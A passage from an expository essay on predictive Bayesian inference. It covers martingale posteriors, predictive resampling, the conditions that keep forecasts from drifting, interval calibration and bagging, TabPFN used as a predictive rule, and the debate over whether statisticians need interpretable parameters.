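Fong and colleagues call this *predictive resampling*. The runs don't depend on one another, so many processors can share the work.

The updating in the third step is essential. If the computer drew heads with probability 2/3 on every toss, the proportion of heads would end up near 2/3 in every run, leaving no uncertainty. With updating, early simulated heads raise the later forecasts, so the proportions vary more between runs. The tosses behave like draws from Pólya's urn started with eight white balls and four black ones, so the long-run proportions follow a Beta(8, 4) distribution, with mean 0.667 and standard deviation 0.131. The standard deviation is 0.130 if each run stops at 1,000 tosses and 0.125 if it stops at 100.

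Beta(8, 4) is also the textbook posterior from a uniform prior. The mathematician Joseph Doob proved in 1949 that, under mild conditions, when the forecasts come from a model and a prior, simulating the rest of the data and computing the parameter gives a draw from the posterior. Fong and colleagues check this with ten measurements from a bell curve. After 1,000 simulated measurements per run, the distribution of the estimated mean is very close to the exact posterior.

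The procedure also works for rules that no proper prior would produce. One such rule sets the probability of heads on the next toss to the observed proportion, s/n, starting from the ten real tosses. The urn then begins with seven white balls and three black ones, and the posterior is Beta(7, 3).

| Forecast of heads | Posterior after 7 heads in 10 | Mean | Standard deviation | Posterior after 10 heads in 10 |
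|---|---|---|---|---|
| (s + 1)/(n + 2) | Beta(8, 4) | 0.667 | 0.131 | Beta(11, 1), mean 0.917 |
| s/n | Beta(7, 3) | 0.700 | 0.138 | Certain that p = 1 |
| (s + 50)/(n + 100) | Beta(57, 53) | 0.518 | 0.047 | Beta(60, 50), mean 0.545 |

The choice of predictive rule serves the same function as a prior. Fong and colleagues accept that this choice is subjective, but say it is no more subjective than the choice of a likelihood.

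The rule s/n extends to any kind of data. The computer picks one of the past observations at random, adds a copy to the record, and picks again from the enlarged record. This is the *Bayesian bootstrap*, which Donald Rubin introduced in 1981. Bradley Efron's bootstrap of 1979 also resamples the data, but it draws only n new observations, never updates the forecast, and computes the estimate from the new observations alone. For seven heads in ten, Efron's method gives a standard deviation of 0.145. This standard deviation measures how much the estimate would vary if someone repeated the ten tosses, whereas the Bayesian bootstrap keeps the ten tosses fixed and simulates different future tosses.

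Once the data are complete, the statistician can compute any quantity she is interested in, such as a median or the slope of the best-fitting line. She doesn't need a model in which that quantity is a parameter indexing a family of distributions.

She may not need an infinite future either. If somebody is going to melt the coin down after twenty tosses, the computer can stop at twenty. Under Laplace's rule, the proportion of heads among all twenty then has mean 0.683 and standard deviation 0.097. De Finetti would not have objected to this distribution, because anyone who watches the tosses can count the heads. His objection applies only when the simulation represents an endless sequence of tosses. Fong and colleagues find early versions of the finite method in work by Roberts. De Finetti had praised Roberts's 1965 proposal to concentrate on predictions.

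*Discussion of Martingale Posterior Distributions* describes a regression to which the statistician keeps adding terms as the data grow. If there are always far more coefficients than observations, some uncertainty about the coefficients remains however much data she collects. The method leaves out this uncertainty unless she adjusts the method to include it.

### Forecasts that don't drift

The proportion of heads in each simulated run has to settle without drifting systematically up or down. Suppose someone always forecasts heads with a probability 0.05 above the proportion so far, up to a maximum of 1. After n tosses, the next simulated toss raises the proportion by 0.05/(n + 1) on average. The sum of these increases has no limit, so the proportion eventually gets close to 1 in every run. The posterior therefore puts all its probability on the coin always landing heads, whatever the real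 tosses were.

Fong and colleagues rule this out by requiring the forecasts to be a martingale, which means that the next result must, on average, leave the forecast unchanged. Forecasts under Laplace's rule satisfy this. Equivalently, all future observations must have the same distribution given the past. After seven heads in ten tosses, for example, tosses 11, 12 and 5,000 must all have the same probability of heads. Probabilists call such a sequence *conditionally identically distributed*, or c.i.d. Battiston and Cappello (2026) note in *Bayesian Predictive Inference Beyond Martingales* that it is enough to check that the next two observations have the same distribution after every possible past.

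Every exchangeable sequence is c.i.d., but some c.i.d. sequences are not exchangeable. One example comes from the earlier rule, under which the first toss fixes all later forecasts at 0.7 after a head and 0.3 after a tail.

Under the c.i.d. condition, the forecasts and the observed frequencies converge to the same limit with probability one. This limit varies between simulation runs, but its average over all the runs equals the present forecast. The joint distribution of any fixed number of observations also approaches an exchangeable one as the observations are taken further in the future.

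Without exchangeability, the forecast can depend on the order of the observations. *Some Cautionary Tales About Bayesian Predictive Inference* (Dreassi, Leisen and colleagues, 2026) mentions a c.i.d. rule that gives recent observations more weight. In one version for a coin, the new forecast probability of heads is 90% of the old forecast plus 10% of the latest result, counting heads as 1 and tails as 0. Starting from 1/2, seven heads followed by three tails lead to a forecast of 0.55, while three tails followed by seven heads lead to 0.70.

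Worse, the forecast under this rule can settle only at 0 or 1, because each toss moves it a tenth of the way toward the result. Every simulated run therefore ends in unbroken heads or unbroken tails. After seven heads and then three tails, the martingale posterior gives probability 0.55 to the coin eventually landing only heads and 0.45 to it eventually landing only tails. The rule meets the martingale condition, but hardly anyone would believe this of a coin that has just landed both ways.

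Fong and colleagues mostly use a smoother rule, designed for continuous measurements. After each observation, the new forecast mixes the old one with a bump near the observed value. A bump of fixed width would break the martingale condition, because the simulated values are already as spread out as the old forecast, and putting a bump around each one would make the new forecast wider on average. Fong and colleagues avoid this with a *copula*, a function that describes how two quantities depend on each other. It adjusts the shape of each bump so that the bumps average out to the old forecast.

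The order of the observations affects this rule too, so Fong and colleagues suggest averaging its forecasts over, for instance, ten random orders. Catalano, Fasano and Rebaudo reply in *Contributed Discussion of Martingale Posterior Distributions* that order can still matter in finite samples. They propose looking for rules that treat any fixed number of observations as exchangeable without requiring an infinite sequence to be exchangeable.

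The weights in the copula rule affect how uncertain its user remains about the parameter. An earlier version gave the bump after the i-th observation a weight of 1/(i + 1). This worked well for forecasting, but Fong and colleagues found that it gave too little uncertainty in the simulations. They use (2 − 1/i)/(i + 1) instead, which raises the weight at the tenth observation from 0.091 to 0.173. Choosing these weights therefore affects the user's uncertainty, as choosing a prior would, though few people would recognise them as a prior.

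### How much drift is tolerable?

The martingale condition is stricter than necessary. In the normal model with variance 1 and a standard normal prior for the mean, the forecast after n measurements has variance 1 + 1/(n + 1). A forecaster might keep the centre of each forecast but fix the variance at 1, as statisticians do when they plug an estimate into a model. After four measurements, her forecast for the fifth has variance 1. But the fifth measurement will shift the centre of her next forecast, so given only the first four, the sixth has variance 1 + 1/36. The fifth and sixth measurements have different distributions, so the rule isn't c.i.d.

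Battiston and Cappello show that if such differences shrink fast enough, the forecasts still converge and observations in the distant future are still nearly exchangeable. At each stage, they measure how far the distribution of the next observation can be from that of the one after it, given the past. The gaps shrink fast enough if their expected sum is finite. Here they shrink roughly in proportion to 1/n², so the sum is finite. Some well-known forecasting methods also meet the condition, including smoothed histograms whose bumps narrow as data accumulate and an online version of the random forest, which averages many decision trees.

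Under the simpler rule, which keeps the predictive variance at 1, each simulated measurement adds a little variance to the long-run mean. After four real measurements, the additions are 1/36 + 1/49 + 1/64 and so on, which total about 0.181. The ordinary Bayesian posterior from the exchangeable rule has a variance of 0.2. Before any measurements, the variance is 0.645 under the simpler rule and 1 under the exchangeable one. A forecaster who uses the simpler rule therefore starts with a firmer opinion about the mean, though she never chose it as a prior.

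Agnoletto, Rigon and Dunson (2026), in *Martingale posteriors for flexible regression via recursive least squares*, prove the general result behind this comparison. They use recursive least squares, a classical formula, to update the coefficients of a regression after each simulated observation. The estimates don't depend on the order of the data. The statistician chooses the distribution of the forecast errors separately, and can use one with heavy tails without changing the estimates.

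If the errors are normal and the predictive variance is σ²(1 + xᵀVx), the predictive rule is identical to standard conjugate Bayesian regression, which uses an ordinary prior, and both assign the same probability to any set of data. Here σ² is the variance of a single observation, and xᵀVx measures how uncertain the fitted value is for predictors x. Using a constant variance σ² instead gives narrower intervals. In simulations with 50 coefficients and 150 observations, 95% intervals had an average width of 0.780 under the conjugate choice and contained the true coefficient 95.5% of the time, compared with 0.723 and 93.6% under the constant variance.

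A rule can also converge but give a posterior centered on the wrong value. *Concentration and Calibration in Predictive Bayesian Inference* (Frazier and Wang, 2026) studies normal forecasts whose mean and variance are each too high by 1/√t at step t. The posterior exists because these errors fade. But if the simulation starts from 100 real measurements with variance 1, the errors raise the long-run mean by about 0.2 in total, which is nearly two posterior standard deviations.

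A posterior can have the right centre but a badly wrong width. In *Post-Corrected Raw-Score Martingale Posterior Sampling for von Mises-Fisher Models*, Xu, Chen and Jiang (2026) distinguish whether a method produces a valid martingale from how much uncertainty it produces. They analyse a rule that moves the parameter along the slope of the log-likelihood, known as the *score*. The average score is zero, so the parameter is a martingale. But the score gets larger as the data become more informative, so the posterior widens when it should narrow.

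If we measure 100 people's heights and know that the standard deviation of heights is 7 cm, the posterior for the mean height should have a standard deviation of about 0.7 cm. With steps of 1/(t + 1) times the score, the simulation's result depends on the units. It gives about 0.014 cm if the heights are in centimetres and 1.4 metres if they are in metres. Xu and colleagues correct the spread at the end of each run, using an estimate of how informative the data are.

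### Does the rule describe the data or estimate them?

Someone who used the rule s/n from the second toss onwards would be certain, after a first head, that every later toss would land heads. She would give probability zero to a record of seven heads in ten tosses, yet the Bayesian bootstrap starts from records like this.

Dreassi and colleagues use this example to separate two readings of a predictive rule. The rule can define the probability of the data, so that each forecast is a conditional probability, or it can estimate an unknown distribution that the data come from. The observed proportion is a very poor choice on the first reading but a sensible one on the second. They accept both readings but object to mixing them. In their view, predictive resampling belongs with the first, and they find it unclear how Fong and colleagues can then include the Bayesian bootstrap.

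A defender could say that the rule applies only from the eleventh toss. The future tosses are then exchangeable, and the posterior is Beta(7, 3). But the forecaster can't describe this as her earlier opinion updated by the ten tosses, because no earlier opinion based on the rule would have allowed those results.

She might instead add a tiny amount of prior weight and forecast heads with probability (s + 0.005)/(n + 0.01). Her posterior after seven heads in ten tosses is then almost exactly Beta(7, 3), and it comes from a proper prior. But before the first toss, this rule gives a 98.6% probability that all ten tosses will land the same way. Few people who use the Bayesian bootstrap believe this. The two rules also illustrate another of Dreassi and colleagues' warnings. Their forecasts become practically identical as the record grows, but the rule without the added weight makes every toss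 match the first, while this one allows any sequence.

*Hill's rule*, named after the statistician Bruce Hill, raises the same issue without repeated values. The past n measurements divide the possible range into n + 1 intervals, and the rule gives each interval the same probability of containing the next measurement. If the first three people measured are 163, 170 and 177 cm tall, the fourth has a probability of 1/4 of being shorter than 163 cm, 1/4 of being between 163 and 170 cm, and so on. This seems to follow from exchangeability, because the fourth person is equally likely to be the shortest, second shortest, second tallest or tallest of the four.

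But those probabilities hold before anyone knows the first three heights. Hill proved that they can't also be the forecasts after every possible set of heights if the data are exchangeable. To see why, suppose the data are numbers between 0 and 1, the first is equally likely to fall anywhere, and Hill's rule spreads its probability evenly within each interval. The density for 0.9 followed by 0.8 is 1/(2 × 0.9), or about 0.56, because the second number falls in the lower interval, which has length 0.9. The density for 0.8 followed by 0.9 is 1/(2 × 0.2), or 2.5. No other distribution for the first number would give both orders the same density for every pair, because its density would have to be proportional both to x and to 1 − x.

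This is no obstacle on the second reading, because a statistician can believe that the data are exchangeable and use Hill's rule to estimate their distribution. *Conformal Prediction = Bayes?* (Datta, Polson and colleagues, 2025) connects the rule to *conformal prediction*, a popular way of putting guaranteed error bars around any algorithm's forecasts. For example, if 20 measurements are exchangeable and have no ties, the range from the smallest to the largest of the first 19 contains the twentieth with probability 18/20. The guarantee is an average over all the data sets that might have occurred, so it doesn't determine a person's probability after seeing one of them.

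Whether Hill's rule is coherent depends on whether an opponent may combine infinitely many bets. Datta and colleagues cite a result by David Lane and William Sudderth that, if he may, he can guarantee a profit against someone who uses such forecasts as her conditional betting prices. No countably additive exchangeable opinion can include all these forecasts, although a finitely additive one can. De Finetti required coherence only for finite combinations of bets, so the rule could be coherent by his standard.

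Dreassi and colleagues' other main target is the comfort that statisticians take from exchangeability in the limit. They build a sequence of measurements from random shocks U₁, U₂, … and noise terms V₁, V₂, …, all of them independent standard normal quantities:

Xₙ = (U₁ + … + Uₙ)/√n + Vₙ.

Late in the sequence, one more shock barely changes the first term, so any ten consecutive measurements look like noisy readings of the same fixed quantity. The sequence is therefore exchangeable in the limit. But the first term keeps drifting. Its covariance between measurements 100 and 101 is 0.995, but between measurements 100 and 10,000 it is 0.1. The average of the measurements doesn't converge, so there is no long-run mean for a posterior to describe.

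The example doesn't apply to c.i.d. rules, or to rules that meet Battiston and Cappello's condition, because their forecasts converge and the forecasts in the example don't. It does show that checking only for exchangeability in the limit isn't enough. Dreassi and colleagues also warn that the usual formula for an interval around a long-run mean can fail even for a c.i.d. sequence. The weighted coin rule, with its choice between 0 and 1, shows that meeting the c.i.d. condition can mean little in practice.

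### How often do the intervals contain the true value?

Suppose the data come from a fixed distribution, and a statistician reports a 95% interval for its mean. If her method is *calibrated*, about 95% of the intervals she computes from new datasets will contain the true mean. This test assumes the second reading, in which there is a true distribution and the rule is meant to approximate it.

Frazier and Wang prove that, under general conditions, a posterior built from predictions concentrates around whatever value the simulated data imply. When estimating a mean, this value will be right if the prediction rule matches the mean of the real distribution, even if it gets the rest of the distribution wrong. For the posterior's width to be right, the rule must also match the variance, because the posterior's uncertainty comes from the variance of the simulated data, while the error in the sample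 mean comes from the variance of the real data. If the simulated data have half the variance of the real data, only about 83% of the 95% intervals will, in theory, contain the true mean in large samples.

In their simulations, with 100 to 500 observations, the intervals contained the true mean 92% to 96% of the time when the rule used the sample variance. When they halved the rule's variance, coverage fell to between 71% and 75%, and when they doubled it, coverage was 100%. The results were nearly the same for skewed data as for data from a bell curve, so the shape of the forecasts mattered much less than their spread. A rule for coin tosses can't get the variance wrong in this way, because the probability of heads also determines the variance of a single toss.

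Wang, Fong and Frazier (2026), in *Bagged Martingale Posteriors*, propose a remedy based on Efron's bootstrap. They draw new data sets from the real data at random with replacement, start some runs from each, and pool the results, rather than starting every run from the real data. The pooled posterior includes the variation between data sets as well as the variation between simulated futures. In their simulations with a variance fixed at half the correct value, coverage rose from 77–86% to 97–99.5%.

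Bagging widens the posterior even when the original rule was right. For seven heads in ten tosses and the rule s/n, it raises the standard deviation from 0.138 to 0.195. In general, it doubles the posterior variance when the rule was already calibrated, so intervals meant to have 95% coverage are about 1.4 times as wide as necessary and contain the true value about 99.4% of the time.

The drawback can be much greater in regression. Wang and colleagues simulated 250 observations with 200 predictors, of which 50 had an effect, and examined the intervals for those 50 coefficients. In half of the experiments, the errors had constant variance, as the rule assumed. In the other half, the variance was five times as large for observations with an extreme value of the first predictor. They took the starting estimates either from ridge regression, which shrinks all coefficients towards zero, or from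 a "spike-and-slab" method, which assumes that many are practically zero.

| Starting estimates | Error variance | Coverage without bagging | Coverage with bagging | Average width without bagging | Average width with bagging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ridge | Constant | 90.5% | 91.4% | 0.72 | 2.77 |
| Ridge | Uneven | 78.5% | 92.4% | 0.72 | 2.84 |
| Spike-and-slab | Constant | 83.5% | 92.7% | 0.35 | 0.63 |
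| Spike-and-slab | Uneven | 70.2% | 94.7% | 0.36 | 0.90 |

With ridge estimates and constant variance, bagging made the intervals nearly four times as wide but raised their coverage by less than one percentage point. Bagging worked far better with the spike-and-slab estimates.

An explicit prior didn't protect against the uneven errors. In the ridge case, an ordinary Bayesian posterior with the same model had 78.7% coverage, practically the same as the unbagged martingale posterior. Both methods assume constant variance, which was false here. The predictive method's advantage was speed. For the spike-and-slab model, bagging a full Bayesian analysis took about 23 minutes, while bagging the martingale posterior took 28 seconds.

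### Trained networks as predictive rules

A neural network that forecasts well could also serve as the rule. *TabMGP* (Ng, Fong and colleagues, 2025) uses TabPFN, a network that predicts one column of a table from the others. To simulate a new row, it copies the predictors from a randomly chosen earlier row and draws the outcome from TabPFN's forecast. It adds this row to the table and repeats the process. Once the table is long enough, the statistician computes the quantity she wants, such as a regression coefficient, then starts again from the original table.

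Simeone and Romano (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification and Data Efficiency in AI*, suggest that choosing such a network may be easier in practice than eliciting a prior and a likelihood. It is easier for the user because the network's designers have already chosen both. They trained TabPFN on artificial tables, each generated by drawing a model's parameters from a prior and then drawing data from the model. The network learned to approximate the forecasts that a Bayesian with those models and priors would make.

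Designers who train a forecasting network on simulated data choose a prior when they choose how to simulate the data, although the user sees only the forecasts. Suppose they train a network on tosses of simulated coins, reward it for giving high probability to the results that occur, and draw each coin's chance of heads uniformly between 0 and 1. After seven heads in ten tosses, the best possible network gives a probability of 2/3 that the next toss is heads, as Laplace's rule does. If they draw the chances from a Beta(50, 50) distribution instead, the best network gives 0.52.

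A network that reproduced the Bayesian forecasts exactly would satisfy the martingale condition, but real networks only approximate those forecasts. Ng and colleagues cite work from 2024 and 2025 showing that networks of this kind need not satisfy the condition, and their own plots suggest that TabPFN also departs slightly from Battiston and Cappello's weaker condition. In 2025, Thomas Nagler and David Rügamer responded to such findings by using TabPFN for only the first forecast and a copula rule for the rest of the simulation. Ng and colleagues instead use TabPFN throughout, arguing that the conditions are sufficient but not necessary. They report coverage close to the intended level and often better results than standard Bayesian methods or hand-built predictive rules.

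Nobody can yet prove that TabPFN's simulated runs converge, so researchers rely on checks. One check tracks the average distance between the original estimate and the estimate from the lengthened table. If this distance levels off as the table grows, they take that as evidence of a stable limit. But an average over many runs can level off even if no single run settles. In Dreassi and colleagues' wandering sequence, the running mean keeps changing within each run but has a stable distribution across runs, so the sequence would pass this check. Following individual runs over several doublings of the table's length would be a better test. Ng and colleagues' coverage results are stronger evidence, though only for data like those they tried.

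They give two reasons for not using a language model in the same way. First, its forecasts depend on the order of the examples in its input, whereas TabPFN ignores the order of the rows. Second, its developers trained it to predict text, not to approximate Bayesian forecasts for tables. A user could average a language model's forecasts over many orders of the examples, but that would not solve the second problem.

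## What is lost without interpretable parameters?

TabPFN, the trained network that forecasts one column of a table from the others, has a great many internal weights, none of which means anything to the person using it. This doesn't matter if people want only forecasts from statistics, and some statisticians have come close to saying that forecasts are all people should want. De Finetti was asking what a probability can be about, while these statisticians say that researchers should report predictions.

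### The case for reporting predictions

In *Predictivism and Sample Reuse*, Geisser (1975) complained that statisticians turn a client's loosely worded question into one about a parameter, then answer with a precise statement about something that often doesn't exist. The client can't catch a mistake, because nobody can observe the parameter. A statistician who predicts observables risks being shown wrong, because the client can hold back a random part of the data and privately test the predictions on it. Geisser suspected that this risk was one reason statisticians preferred parameters.

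One of Geisser's own methods works without any meaningful parameter. Suppose a researcher guessed 10 for some quantity, and 25 measurements then average 12 with a standard deviation of 5. The method forecasts the next measurement by a weighted average of 10 and 12. To find the weight, it leaves out each measurement in turn, forecasts it from the guess and the average of the other 24, and chooses the weight with the smallest average squared error. The measured average gets a weight of 0.74, so the forecast is about 11.5. Geisser insisted that such a weight has no true value and is just a convenient way to make a forecast.

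Dennis Lindley, a leading British Bayesian, used to tell colleagues to concentrate on Roman letters (the data x and y) instead of Greek ones (the parameter θ). Dawid recalls the advice in *A Conversation with A. Philip Dawid*, an interview with Vovk and Shafer (2023), and describes prediction as a special case of concentrating on observables.

Wechsler (1989), in *Exchangeability and Predictivism*, used the word *predictivism* for a milder rule, that a statistician may use a parameter only if it follows from a judgement, such as exchangeability, about observables. Vovk (2024), in *The diachronic Bayesian*, similarly describes starting with one probability distribution for the observations and splitting it into a model and a prior only if that is convenient. Wechsler saw an advantage in arguments with non-Bayesians. If the prior and the likelihood are two parts of one opinion about observables,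 a critic who calls the prior subjective has to say the same about the likelihood. But he admitted that opinions about observables may be no easier to elicit than priors and models.

The argument that matters most to working scientists is that other researchers can corroborate or refute a prediction by experiment. Billheimer (2019) makes this argument in *Predictive Inference and Scientific Reproducibility*, where he calls the usual tests and estimates of parameters "noble, but misguided". He adds that readers can use the probability of a future result to judge how reliable a study is, even if nobody ever repeats it.

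Leo (2024) agrees with Billheimer in *Prediction isn’t everything, but everything is prediction*, a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, and asks readers to name an aim of inferential statistics that cannot be restated as prediction. Readers proposed several candidates, some much harder to restate than others.

### Sixty recoveries against fifty

Suppose 60 of 100 treated patients recover in a clinical trial, and 50 of 100 control patients recover with standard care. With a uniform prior for each recovery rate, Laplace's rule gives the next treated patient a recovery probability of 61/102, or 0.598, and the next control patient 51/102, or 0.500. The posteriors for the two rates are Beta(61, 41) and Beta(51, 51). Their difference has a mean of 0.098 and a standard deviation of 0.069, so the probability that the recovery rate is higher with the treatment is about 0.92.

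Suppose the trial had ten times as many patients and the same proportions recovered. The next-patient forecasts are 0.600 and 0.500, almost exactly as before. But the standard deviation of the difference between the recovery rates falls to 0.022, and the probability that the treatment's rate is higher is above 0.99999.

A doctor who has one patient to treat and cares only about recovery needs only the next-patient forecasts, which favour the treatment after either trial. An official deciding whether to pay for another trial needs to know how firm the evidence is, and she can't learn that from those two numbers.

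A predictivist can reply that she should instead ask how likely treated patients are to do better in a large future group. The table gives the probability of strictly more recoveries among treated patients than among an equal number of control patients.

| Future patients in each group | After the trial with 100 per group | After the trial with 1,000 per group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 100 | 0.83 | 0.90 |
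| 1,000 | 0.91 | 0.999 |
| 10,000 | 0.92 | Over 0.9999 |

With one patient in each group, the two trials lead to the same answer, and a tie is the most likely outcome. With 10,000 in each group, the probabilities are practically the same as those for the unknown rates. After the smaller trial, the official can also be 95% sure that 10,000 treated patients would have between 380 fewer and 2,340 more recoveries than 10,000 control patients. After the larger trial, the range is 540 to 1,450 more and, like the probabilities, it is about patients whom somebody could count.

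How much new results would change the forecasts also shows how firm the evidence is. If the next ten treated patients all failed to recover, the forecast would fall from 0.598 to 0.545 after the smaller trial, but only from 0.600 to 0.594 after the larger one.

So the predictivist recovers everything the two posteriors contain about the treatment. The predictive version can even be more useful. Billheimer's reader, wondering whether a repeat of the smaller trial would again favour the treatment, should look at 0.83 rather than 0.92, because the repeat would have its own chance variation. But one repeat can do little to refute a probability of 0.83, so people would need to follow up many trials to check such forecasts.

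A small disadvantage of the predictive version is that its answer depends on the size of the future group. Researchers comparing trials must first agree on a size, which they wouldn't need to do with a recovery rate. A reader of Leo's post made this point about replacing "2% of people have the disease" with "two people in a room of 100", which is easier to picture but only describes a room of that size.

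### What scientists do with parameters

Gelman replied to Leo that even someone who cares only about prediction can be interested in parameters, because parameters can generalise to new settings in a way that forecasts from observed patterns alone cannot. He linked this to *poststratification*, which means estimating a quantity for each kind of person and then reweighting the estimates to match a new population.

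Suppose half of the trial's patients were over 60, with these recovery rates:

| Patients | Control | Treated | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 60 | 55% | 70% | 15 points |
| Over 60 | 45% | 50% | 5 points |

At a hospital where four-fifths of the patients are over 60, the treatment should raise the recovery rate by 7 points (0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 15), compared with 10 in the trial. A predictivist can also forecast each age group separately, by treating patients as exchangeable only within their own group.

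But suppose the new hospital's older patients are sicker, and only 30% of them recover with standard care. Someone who carries over the trial's forecast for treated older patients expects 50% of them to recover. Someone who carries over the effect adds 5 percentage points to 30% and expects 35%. The trial's data can't show which is right, because that depends on how the treatment works. To state the second opinion, a person has to think of the effect as something that stays the same while the outcomes change.

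Effects often vary between studies. In *Large-Scale Replication Projects in Contemporary Psychological Research*, McShane, Tackett and colleagues, including Gelman, analyze repeated psychology experiments with multilevel models, which have a parameter for the size of that variation. Suppose the treatment's effect averages 10 points across hospitals and varies according to a bell curve. The treatment does harm at about 2% of hospitals if the standard deviation is 5 points, and at about 25% if it is 15. A hospital that wasn't in any of the studies would therefore want to know the standard deviation as well as the average.

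Parameters also let people add what they already know. Suppose ward records show that 500 of 1,000 earlier patients recovered with standard care, and the doctors consider those patients comparable to the control group. Including the records in the estimate of the control group's recovery rate leaves the next-patient forecasts at 0.598 for treatment and 0.500 for control. But the probability that the treatment has the higher recovery rate rises from 0.92 to 0.97. A predictivist could get the same result by judging the earlier patients exchangeable with the control patients, so the parameter is convenient here but not necessary.

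In physics, a parameter can connect different kinds of observation. Another of Leo's readers gave the example of dropping balls in a vacuum chamber to measure gravity. If a ball takes 0.64 seconds to fall two metres, the acceleration due to gravity, g, is about 9.8 metres per second squared. Anyone who knows g can then predict that a one-metre pendulum will take 2.0 seconds to swing there and back. On the Moon, where g is about 1.6, the fall takes 1.6 seconds and the swing takes 4.9. A forecasting rule based only on falling balls gives no forecast for a pendulum. A predictivist could write down one joint distribution for falls and swings, and call g a label for how they depend on each other, but it is hard to see how anyone would arrive at that distribution without the physics, which already contains g.

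One reader mocked the idea by offering to restate the measurement of Saturn's mass as a prediction of its value once it is known more precisely. If this counts as a prediction, predictivism rules out nothing. Geisser accepted something like it, since he regarded the speed of light as potentially observable because people can measure it, though with some error. He objected to parameters that are "completely artificial constructs". That is a sensible place to draw the line, but it means that his predictivism gives little reason to object to physicists' parameters, and that a statistician has to decide case by case which parameters are artificial.

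### Finding the part that is wrong

If a model has parts that mean something, people can criticise them separately. *Induction within a model, deductive inference for model evaluation* (Gelman, 2011) discusses work by Gelman and Cosma Shalizi that treats model building and checking as *hypothetico-deductive*. The researcher works out what the model implies, compares that with data, and revises the model when the two disagree.

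An example from the replies to Leo shows why the parts matter. A biologist wants to know how many bacteria are in a test tube. She dilutes the sample tenfold, four times, then puts some on a plate and counts the colonies. In the model, the count follows a Poisson distribution with mean 0.0001 × λ, where λ is the number of bacteria in the tube. A count of 30 therefore suggests about 300,000 bacteria.

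Suppose she prepares five plates and counts 12, 55, 28, 41 and 14 colonies. The average is still 30, but the variance is about 330, while in a Poisson distribution it would be about 30. The assumption that the bacteria were spread evenly through the liquid is probably wrong. A forecasting rule that learned from enough past counts might predict the next count well, with a suitably wide range, but it wouldn't identify uneven mixing as the likely problem, which she could fix by stirring the tube.

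A search for the faulty part can fail because different faults can produce the same data. If each dilution reduced the concentration to 9% instead of 10%, an average of 30 colonies would mean about 457,000 bacteria, and no number of plates could reveal the error. A strict predictivist who cares only about plates has no reason to mind, but the biologist does, because she wanted to know how many bacteria were in the tube. That number is an observable by Geisser's standard, since someone could in principle have counted them.

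Fortini and Petrone favour the predictive approach, but they accept that parameters may be interpretable even if nobody can strictly observe them, and they call inference a core problem of statistics. They find direct prediction especially attractive in complex settings, where models and parameters tend to lose their interpretation. This seems right, because the biologist would have to give up her question if she stopped talking about λ, whereas we lose no explanation by leaving the weights of a neural network uninterpreted.

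### Can predictions support a theory?

The philosopher Deborah Mayo raised a more general difficulty in *Query*, a post on her blog. Suppose someone assigns probabilities only to events, and a theory's predictions keep coming true in many kinds of experiment. He can't say that the theory is now probable. Mayo argued that he can't even say that past successes make future ones probable, because that is a general rule, and he assigns no probabilities to general rules.

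The statistician Christian Hennig replied on de Finetti's behalf that a person may write down a prior that includes the theory, but only as a device for working out forecasts. After enough successes, those forecasts will be about the same as if the theory were true, and de Finetti wouldn't want any further support for it. This answers the charge about the general rule, because the person's opinion already includes a forecast for every possible past, so he doesn't need a separate rule.

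Measuring an opinion accurately doesn't show that the opinion is any good. Mayo objected that even a perfectly reliable reading of someone's degrees of belief would not identify anything relevant to science. David Rohde, who defended de Finetti in the same discussion, conceded that the approach aims to help people make decisions and express their uncertainty clearly, not to find a true model. That may be enough for a health service choosing between two treatments. But a pharmacologist who wants to design a better drug has to know why the current one works, which requires claims about mechanisms that she can test and reject.

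### Parameters computed from a complete population

One compromise keeps many parameters but defines them in terms of observables. As with martingale posteriors, a parameter is whatever one would compute from the complete population. Hill (1989), in *Bayesian Nonparametric Prediction and Statistical Inference*, used a finite version of this definition. He described a population by the values that occur in it and the number of units with each value, and he put his prior on that description. He concluded that the usual sharp distinction between prediction and inference about parameters is "largely illusory", and he wanted infinite populations only for approximations and insight.

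The definition works best when the population already exists. Iglesias, Loschi and colleagues (2009), in *A note on extendibility and predictivistic inference in finite populations*, call quantities such as a finite population's total or maximum *operational parameters*. One example is the number of faulty bulbs in an unopened crate. Bolfarine, Gasco and Iglesias (1998), in *The Operational Baysean Approach for Finite Populations*, treat regression coefficients the same way.

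A prior on an operational parameter can express some opinions that no prior on an unknown chance can. Suppose an inspector is certain that a crate of 1,000 bulbs contains at least one faulty bulb. If she has a prior on a fault rate p and treats the bulbs as independent given p, her probability that no bulb is faulty is the average of (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰. This is zero only if she is certain that p = 1, which means that every bulb is faulty. If she instead has a prior on the *number* of faulty bulbs, she can give zero faulty bulbs a probability of zero and divide the probability among the other numbers as she likes.

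Treatment effects fit the definition too, at least partly. In his reply to Leo, Gelman recalled the statistician Donald Rubin's view that statistical inference is all about missing data. Each of the 200 patients in the smaller trial has two possible outcomes, one with the treatment and one without it, and the researchers see only one of them. If forecasts fill in the missing outcomes, the expected number of recoveries is 119.8 had everyone received the treatment (60 observed plus 59.8 forecast) and 100 had nobody received it (50 observed plus 50 forecast). The difference is 19.8 recoveries in 200 patients, or 9.9 percentage points.

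Here, however, nobody could ever complete the data, because no patient can both receive the treatment and go without it. Researchers can still check the average effect by comparing two large groups, but the missing data matter for questions about individuals. Suppose 60% of patients recover with the treatment and 50% recover without it. The treatment might help 10% of patients and harm nobody, or it might help 50% and harm 40%. Both possibilities give the same recovery rates, so researchers could not tell them apart with a trial of this kind, however large.

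Now suppose that a treated patient has recovered, and a court wants to know whether the treatment was the cause. The probability that she would not have recovered without it could be anything from 1/6 to 5/6. One of Leo's readers said this kind of attribution was the only question that didn't seem answerable in terms of predictions. Adding parameters doesn't answer it either, but it lets someone state the missing assumption explicitly. For example, if we assume the treatment never prevents a recovery, the probability is exactly 1/6.

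Physical constants pose a different problem for the definition. Suppose everyone who times a two-metre fall starts the stopwatch 0.02 seconds late. The complete record of all timed falls, past and future, would give g as about 10.4 m/s² instead of 9.8 m/s². Physicists would call that an error in the record, so they can't use g to mean whatever value the complete record gives.

Transfer to new settings is also difficult. Rinaldo, Tibshirani and Wasserman (2019), in *Comment*, ask what a regression parameter means, particularly when the model is wrong, and suggest that predictive quantities may be a better target. Defining the parameter by the complete population gives it a meaning, but that meaning depends on who or what is in the population.

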